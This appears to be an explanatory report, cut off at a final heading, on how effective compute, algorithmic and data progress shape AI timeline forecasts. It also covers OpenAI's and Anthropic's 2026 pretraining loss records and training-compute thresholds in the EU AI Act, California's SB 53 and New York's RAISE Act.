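Forecasters combine hardware and software in a measure called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute multipliers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of a base year counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

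Researchers estimate how fast the multipliers grow by measuring how much less compute each year's models need to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. All the networks trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so better data contributed little or nothing to this gain.

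Later estimates for language models compare systems that were trained on different text. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate uses losses on two standard text collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank, according to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of forecasting notes. Either a better design or better training text can lower a model's losses, and the estimate counts both as "algorithmic progress". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses scores on an index of benchmarks. Aaron Scher fitted a trend at each capability level, and the 60-fold figure in the title is a weighted average of those trends. Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI collects these and other estimates. The ranges below are 95% intervals, except in the last two rows, where they are 80% intervals.

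| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026, overall guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. In their 2024 model, Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer has equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption, the true rate might be up to nine times lower.

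A forecaster who takes one of these trends and adds a saving from better data is likely to count the data twice. Suppose the true trend is threefold a year, which is twofold from algorithms multiplied by 1.5-fold from data. Adding another 1.5-fold for data raises the trend to 4.5-fold. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, a capability that is really five years away then appears to be 4.3 years away, about eight months too soon. The forecast date should change only if the saving is larger than the past trend already implies.

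Forecasters can make the same mistake with hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. When the company buys more chips, the figure falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. The company then gets back to 60%, which its engineers could call a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But a forecaster who counts all the new chips at 60% has already included that improvement.

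### How much of software progress is data?

Nobody has separated the contributions of data and algorithms well. The essay on algorithmic progress makes a rough attempt using nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. The essay divides this into sixfold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from running the chips more efficiently, fivefold from better learning algorithms, and eightfold from better data, but these factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. Only the last two reduce FLOP. Together they give a 40-fold saving, or 1.7-fold a year, and data accounts for slightly more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

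Ho and colleagues also tried to split their estimate into gains that let a model do as well with fewer parameters and gains that let it do as well with less text. Most of the progress seemed to come from using text more efficiently. But the uncertainty was very large, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues point to a different source. They retrained older and newer kinds of network and found that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from switching to transformers and to Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and they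 took their figure for data from earlier literature instead of measuring it.

If they are right, part of the apparently steady progress in software is a by-product of growing compute. A forecast that multiplies the two trends would then be too optimistic for periods when compute grows slowly, because software progress would slow too. Gains from better data might slow less, although they may also depend on scale.

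Distillation from a larger model complicates the estimates further. DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. This saves compute for a company that wants to catch up, but someone has to train the larger model first. Epoch AI notes in its survey that distillation lowers the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give access to higher ones. Measured rates of catching up, such as Scher's, can therefore overstate how quickly new capabilities will arrive.

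Underestimating software progress also leads to large errors. Cotra assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years. That is a 1.3- to 1.4-fold improvement a year, lower than every estimate in the table. The median date in the 2020 report was around 2050. The survey cites the blogger Scott Alexander's view that this assumption may have made the date more than a decade too late.

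### Will compute keep growing?

The date-shift formula assumes steady growth, so the value of a saving depends on how long developers can keep enlarging their runs. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
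| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing signals through the network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

It estimated that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible, which would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2's. It projected that power would run short first, then chips. Its estimate of the limit set by data has the widest range, and only the low end of that range is below the projected run. Companies may still choose not to pay for a run of that size, which would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

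Longer training runs are a temporary source of growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit around 2027. Once they stop lengthening, fivefold annual growth in compute will fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

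The leading companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is now rising fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that once a few companies hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production. If chip sales still grow 2.5-fold a year at that point, as they do now, a threefold saving would equal 1.2 years of growth in compute instead of 0.7.

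Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, describes a sharper slowdown after about 2028. Developers have multiplied their spending every year, and they will eventually run out of money to keep doing so. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, compared with less than five at today's pace. A shortage of text would add to the slowdown, because larger runs need more text and repeating existing text helps less and less. A fall in chip makers' profit margins could soften the slowdown, but only once. Nesov does not particularly expect this scenario, which assumes that neither reinforcement learning nor any other new method transforms AI first.

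### Learning from fewer examples

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the opposing case. It considers a period in which AI systems do AI research and build better AI systems, which speed up the research further. Hardware grows little during this period, and progress comes from software. The paper argues that software progress consists of getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it does not need an ever-larger supply of text. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

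Forethought expects data to slow progress in two ways. First, developers have so far improved data largely by drawing on what people already know, through filtering, expert demonstrations and practice tasks built from real software. Once AI exceeds the best human work, it will have to produce better examples itself, which takes more computation. Second, AI systems understand today's methods partly because people have written so much about them. A method that an AI has just invented comes with no textbooks or code, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of documents. Forethought thinks these problems would make every step harder by a similar amount, so progress would still accelerate. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion.

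The argument depends on AI researchers finding a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Humans show that such learning is possible. Forethought also argues that learning algorithms carry over to new domains far better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can train a network for either game. An algorithm that needed as few examples as a person could learn most jobs from a modest amount of data. In four months, 1,000 people recording their work in one job would produce more than 300 years of experience.

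Nesov also thinks that machines don't need much more data in principle, because humans manage with so little. But Nesov sees no reason why methods that let machines learn as efficiently have to arrive by 2027 or even 2035, while Forethought expects automated research to find them quickly.

The evidence so far does not settle this. Forethought says it is unclear how much less data language models trained from scratch need than they used to. The known ways of learning more from a fixed pool of text take much more compute. Kim and colleagues' ensembles, for example, used ten times the compute for the equivalent of 1.8 times the text, which is an inefficient use of compute when hardware is the scarce input. If the new methods need large runs to develop, the slowdown could be severe. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed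 large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Forethought accepts that such a compute shortage "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion, though it regards this as a separate problem from data.

### How much do current timelines rest on training compute?

Forecasters now rely less on training compute than Cotra did in 2020, but many still use it in their models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to predict when AI will fully automate coding. The model sets a level of effective compute at which this happens and then projects how fast effective compute grows, according to the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). To set the level, the forecasters extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speedup AI gives programmers, or the leading company's revenue.

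The model starts from the current level and growth of AI capability, which already include past savings from data, so only an unexpected future saving would change its forecast dates. It has no separate term for data and assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen the timelines a bit, at least if synthetic data turn out to be unreliable. The August update also says that treating training compute as one number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

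In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts for reasons that had little to do with compute. The evaluation organisation METR had spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic. In a report quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI itself. This finding concerns only the change in pace, so training compute growing at its usual rate could still have contributed much of the underlying progress.

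Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been otherwise. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than only on the best human ones. Most of their methods extrapolate measures of research itself, such as how well AI chooses experiments, how much it speeds up staff, and what share of research tasks it can do. One method still uses the AI Futures Model, which includes effective compute, but discards simulated histories that do not match the observed acceleration.

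The methods' forecasts differ by more than a typical data saving would shift any one of them. When the filtered model has to match only the latest acceleration, its median is February 2027, while extrapolating the speedup that staff members report gives mid-2028. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a threefold saving would bring a forecast forward by five months. If progress is now twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same saving would bring it forward by about ten weeks.

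Cotra (2026) has made a similar change of method. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* extrapolates from METR's measured acceleration, and the naive version of this extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Most of the new forecasts rely heavily on about a year of evidence from one company, and outsiders cannot check much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

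## Do the loss records published in 2026 show performance outrunning compute?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from the compute used to train it, so a developer's loss records over several years can show whether compute still predicts performance. The leading companies had mostly kept these records private, but in November 2026 OpenAI published its own in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic released a similar curve less than two weeks later.

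### The bend in OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's record covers 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that usually follows. OpenAI tested them on a fixed snapshot of company code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. It reports the results as log-perplexity, another name for the loss per token.

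GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's newest models have losses below 0.8, and the one that began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%.

Most of the recent fall in loss happened within a few months. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

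The two rates lead to very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one.

### How much compute would explain it?

Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the reducible loss, L − E, is proportional to C^−0.178 for compute-optimal models. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

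yearly fall in loss = 0.178 × (L − E) × ln g

When compute grows at a steady rate, the loss falls more and more slowly because L − E keeps shrinking. The loss falls faster only if compute grows faster, or if better algorithms or data have the same effect. Here g includes all three, so it measures growth in effective compute.

L − E is the same on both lines where they meet, so ln g must have risen 7.1-fold. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year before the bend, it would now have to grow about 90,000-fold a year, which is not believable. If it had been growing 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold a year. So the bend makes sense only if OpenAI's pretraining had been improving slowly beforehand.

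The growth rates depend on E, the loss that would remain with a perfect model. Pachocki says nobody knows E for OpenAI's code, though a developer that expects to reach 0.68 presumably thinks E is lower than that. The table assumes a loss of about 0.9 at the bend. The last column assumes OpenAI took three and a half years to go from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the 0.76 model.

| Assumed floor (E) | Yearly growth before the bend | Yearly growth since the bend | Yearly average since GPT-4 |
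|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 19-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.65 | 1.6-fold | 33-fold | 4.0-fold |

With a low floor, the pace since the bend is close to the usual growth in frontier training compute, about fivefold a year, and the slow years before it are unusual. With a high floor, the pace in 2026 looks extraordinary, but the average since GPT-4 is still below fivefold a year, even including any gains from better algorithms and data. On these figures, OpenAI's progress in reducing loss has not outrun the industry's growth in compute over the whole period, because it fell behind before the bend and only partly caught up afterwards.

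The exponent is also uncertain because it comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters, trained on general text. Sardana and colleagues' runs imply an exponent of about 0.10, which would raise the averages in the last column to between 2.2-fold and 11-fold a year. Even the upper figure is below the 15-fold growth in effective compute that a forecaster might assume.

Growth of 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold before the bend is lower than most estimates of software progress alone. OpenAI's methods may still have improved, because a developer can use a more efficient method to train a smaller model that has the same loss and is cheaper to run. A record of losses would not show that progress. GPT-4.5, which Mowshowitz describes as larger, had a loss of 0.876, lower than that of other OpenAI models of its time.

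### Delayed scaling, automation or better data

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend. gw estimates that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem came five or six months later. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up in a few overlapping steps. gw does not claim to be certain of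 this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

The slow growth before the bend fits delayed scaling well. If delayed scaling is the main cause, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and the loss should then fall at a rate that matches the company's current growth in compute. In that case, extending the 0.156 trend into 2027 would be a mistake, because the gain from catching up happens only once.

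By contrast, if AI systems are finding better training methods, the compute needed to reach a given loss should keep falling quickly even when training runs stop growing. Pachocki thinks many pretraining advances could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they recently did in mathematics. So far, though, OpenAI attributes only a small part of the acceleration to automation.

Better data could also bend the curve, particularly because the test text is all code. A model trained on more or better code will predict OpenAI's code better even if it predicts other text no better. The effect can be large. In Roberts and colleagues' biggest experiment, rewritten text cut the model's loss on programming languages by 37% but did not improve its loss on a standard sample of English web text. By comparison, OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model.

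If a change in the training text caused much of the bend, the loss should have fallen far more on code than on ordinary prose. OpenAI could check this by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on several kinds of text. It already acknowledges part of this problem in its post, which leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given what they were trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability.

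### Could the bend be an artifact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it is right but accepts that it could be, since OpenAI acknowledges that there is little held-out data.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have distorted the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used a newer one, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Loss is an average per token, so it rises if each token covers more text. If the new tokens were 5% longer, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 with the new tokenizer, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a clear improvement instead of almost none.

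Leaving a tokenizer switch like this uncorrected would make the early years look too flat, which would exaggerate the change in slope. It could not produce the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Dividing the total loss by bytes of text instead of tokens removes the problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that developers may need to do this to compare their models.

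Microsoft has also given the low losses some independent support. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But one model's loss is not enough to confirm the shape of a four-year curve, and Microsoft has not shown how MAI-2's predecessors did on the same test.

### The same loss with very different abilities

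Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He plots the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models beside those of OpenAI's, and both fall over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development.

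The article also compares loss with an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

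GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1, with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

These gains come largely from reinforcement learning after pretraining. It teaches a model to work through a problem in many steps before answering, which greatly improves its results on mathematics and code. The base model's loss doesn't reflect these gains because OpenAI and Anthropic measure it before this training begins. Pachocki lists the same limitation, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

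Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 would have taken more than two and a half years. This comparison is approximate because Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch AI's, though o1 scores almost the same on both.

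Capability and loss also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time and stayed that way for more than a year. A forecaster would have needed the index to notice the arrival of reasoning models and the loss to see clearly that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

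The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that each company's capability trend has roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both changes, with Anthropic adopting it later. METR instead attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's contribution to research, and the newest forecasts rely heavily on that acceleration as evidence. There are too few public scores to decide between the two explanations.

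Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a forecast based on total training compute can still account for some of these gains. But the forecast cannot treat all FLOPs the same, because pretraining lowers the recorded loss, while reinforcement learning raises benchmark scores without changing that loss.

### Why the records cannot isolate data

Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a developer's loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The corrected Chinchilla exponent implies that effective compute rose about fivefold. The loss would fall by the same amount whether the developer used five times as many FLOP, found an algorithm that needs a fifth as many, or trained on better text with the same effect.

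The records also don't separate the different meanings of "more data". A lower loss could come from a larger pool of text (U), processing more tokens (D) or choosing better ones, and these affect training compute differently.

Separating them requires knowing each model's active parameters, tokens processed, distinct tokens and text mixture, and the compute used to generate and select that text. OpenAI's post gives none of these figures for its 13 models. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but an upper limit is not enough to fit a curve.

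Even complete figures would not fully show how much of the fall in loss came from algorithms and how much from scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory. If OpenAI fixed a problem that had stopped it from scaling up, as gw suspects, the fix and the extra compute both caused the fall in loss, and their contributions can't be cleanly separated.

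The effect of data is easier to isolate by experiment. Patel and Han did this with public datasets and model recipes from different years. They judged the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different datasets. OpenAI's loss record has this weakness, since OpenAI has surely changed its training text since GPT-3.5. OpenAI or Anthropic could run the same experiment privately by training small models with a 2023 recipe, some on the text they used in 2023 and others on the text they use now. That would measure what the new text adds, at least at small scale.

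## What would it mean for legal thresholds set in training compute?

Lawmakers want to place duties on the developers of the most capable models, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, so lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability. If better data lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models lawmakers meant to include.

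### The thresholds and what counts toward them

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Applies from | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | August 2025 | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | State legislature |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show it is an exception. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users and the size or quality of the training dataset.

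California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new model above 10²⁶ FLOP and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions that set these thresholds, but only the legislature can change them.

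New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Congress has not set a threshold. The Biden administration issued export rules in January 2025 that covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind them.

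The laws count compute differently. California adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The EU counts compute for everything meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to the Act's preamble. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

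Whether a law counts the compute used to generate synthetic data can determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. Suppose a developer uses a model to rewrite a third of its training tokens, then trains a new model of the same size with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model with N parameters, rewriting takes about 4N operations per token and training takes 6N, so the rewriting adds 22% and brings the EU total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so a run ten times larger, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could stay below the state's threshold even with the same share of rewritten tokens.

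Distillation is harder to deal with, because most of the compute may have gone into training the teacher model. The EU AI Act's description of synthetic data generation fits the step of generating the teacher's answers, but the Act does not list the teacher's own training. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 directly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

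### What a data saving does to a fixed threshold

Suppose a model would need 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and better data cuts this to a third. The developer could then train an equally capable model with 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's reporting duties would no longer apply to it, although its abilities and risks would be the same. The EU's systemic-risk duties would still apply, because it would take a 20-fold saving to bring the model down to the EU threshold.

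The developer may prefer to keep using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a better model, which stays above both thresholds. But a competitor with the same data can now match the original model with a third of the compute, and California's law does not cover the competitor's model. To cover every level of capability it covered before, the state would have to lower its threshold to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A threefold saving in compute is within the range measured so far for filtering, which selects better examples and has given multipliers of 1.8 to 4.7 on benchmark scores. A larger pool of similar text saves much less when the developer already repeats text well. Doubling a pool that was half the optimal size saves about 7%, which matters to a regulator only if the model is already close to the threshold. Processing more tokens with a model of the same size increases training compute.

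Counting the compute used to select data would do little to close the gap, because running a small scoring model adds only a few percent to training compute and can save far more.

### Weaker models above the threshold

Developers often overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run. Such a model can exceed a compute threshold while performing worse than a model below the threshold. The table below uses the corrected Chinchilla formula. The first model is trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Llama 3 8B, and the other two are compute-optimal.

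| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 190 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.902 | Yes |
| 430 billion | 7.3 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.902 | No |
| 710 billion | 11.7 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.888 | No |

California's law would cover the first model but not the third, which has a lower loss. Any compute-optimal model trained with between about 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would have a lower loss than the first model and still fall below the law's threshold. The exact losses are extrapolated a long way, since the formula comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters.

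An older calculation gives a similar result. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) used the original Chinchilla constants and found that a developer could cut the compute needed to run a model about fivefold by using about 16 times as much training compute. On those figures, an overtrained model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would perform like a compute-optimal one with 7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU threshold.

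Covering the overtrained model may be reasonable. It is cheap to run, so more people are likely to use it, and they can make more attempts at each problem for the same money. But if the threshold is meant to pick out the most capable models, including this one is a misclassification.

### Most 2026 Claude models are below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, also gives Kaplan's explanation: algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of capability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding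 10²⁶ FLOP.

The disclosure does not show how much of this efficiency comes from data. "Algorithmic progress" often includes better training text, and Kaplan lists synthetic data, experiments and reinforcement learning among the things that still use huge amounts of compute. The cause hardly matters to a regulator, because any saving lowers the count in the same way. The count also depends on which compute it includes. If Anthropic's figures leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, the EU totals for the same models would be higher.

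Forecasters had expected the number of models above each threshold to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in investment, hardware and the number of models. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
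|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's ranges come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario, and Kumar and Manning's are 90% intervals. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further. Epoch AI counts the two as one model because it counts only new training runs, but a law might count them separately.

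One company's disclosure cannot refute forecasts about the whole industry, because other developers may have trained many models above 10²⁶ FLOP. But outsiders often have to estimate the compute of unpublished runs, and McCandlish believes they overestimate Anthropic's. Both forecasts also assume that the largest runs keep growing steadily, but an individual company's runs do not always grow. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for the model before it, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. There may therefore be fewer models above 10²⁶ FLOP than forecasters expected, but more models with the abilities they associated with that much compute.

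A Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules if Anthropic offers it there. Below 10²⁵ FLOP, only the EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models apply, such as documentation and a summary of the training data, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. Neither model would count as a frontier model under California's SB 53, but Anthropic would still have duties under that law for any other model it trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

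McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Other laws may still apply in such cases. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin mentions that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over attacks on Hugging Face.

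### Why use compute at all?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for compute thresholds. They argue that compute broadly tracks capability, that developers can calculate it before training starts, and that outsiders can check the figure against the hardware used. They recommend a threshold only as a first filter. A model above it should get closer scrutiny, and the results should decide what precautions the model needs. They also expect regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

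The practical part of this argument still holds when data improves, because a developer knows the model size and the number of tokens before a run starts and can calculate 6ND as easily as before. Benchmark scores are available only after training. The EU Act makes use of this advance knowledge by requiring developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

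The link between training compute and capability weakens, and a compute threshold needs that link to work as a first filter. If an overtrained model is wrongly placed above the threshold, closer scrutiny can reveal the mistake, and in the EU the developer can apply for an exception. But nobody examines a capable model that falls below it. Heim and Koessler propose revising the number. Anthropic's disclosure supports doing that as much as it supports giving up on compute, because many of the Claude models below California's threshold may well be above the EU's.

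Training-compute thresholds also don't count compute used after training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that on most language tasks, developers could match a model trained with ten times the compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer. When a computer can easily check answers, as with code or formal proofs, they estimated that the saving in training compute could be 1,000-fold or more. Running a model this way is too expensive to offer to everyone, so a regulator could argue that ordinary users will rarely see these abilities. But the developer can still use them internally, for example to speed up its own AI research.

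Developers could also move compute to where the law does not count it, by training on another model's answers or starting from someone else's trained model. Rules that count cumulative compute, like the EU's, cover much of this. They work less well when the answers come from another company, since the developer may not know how much compute went into producing them.

### Would lowering the number work?

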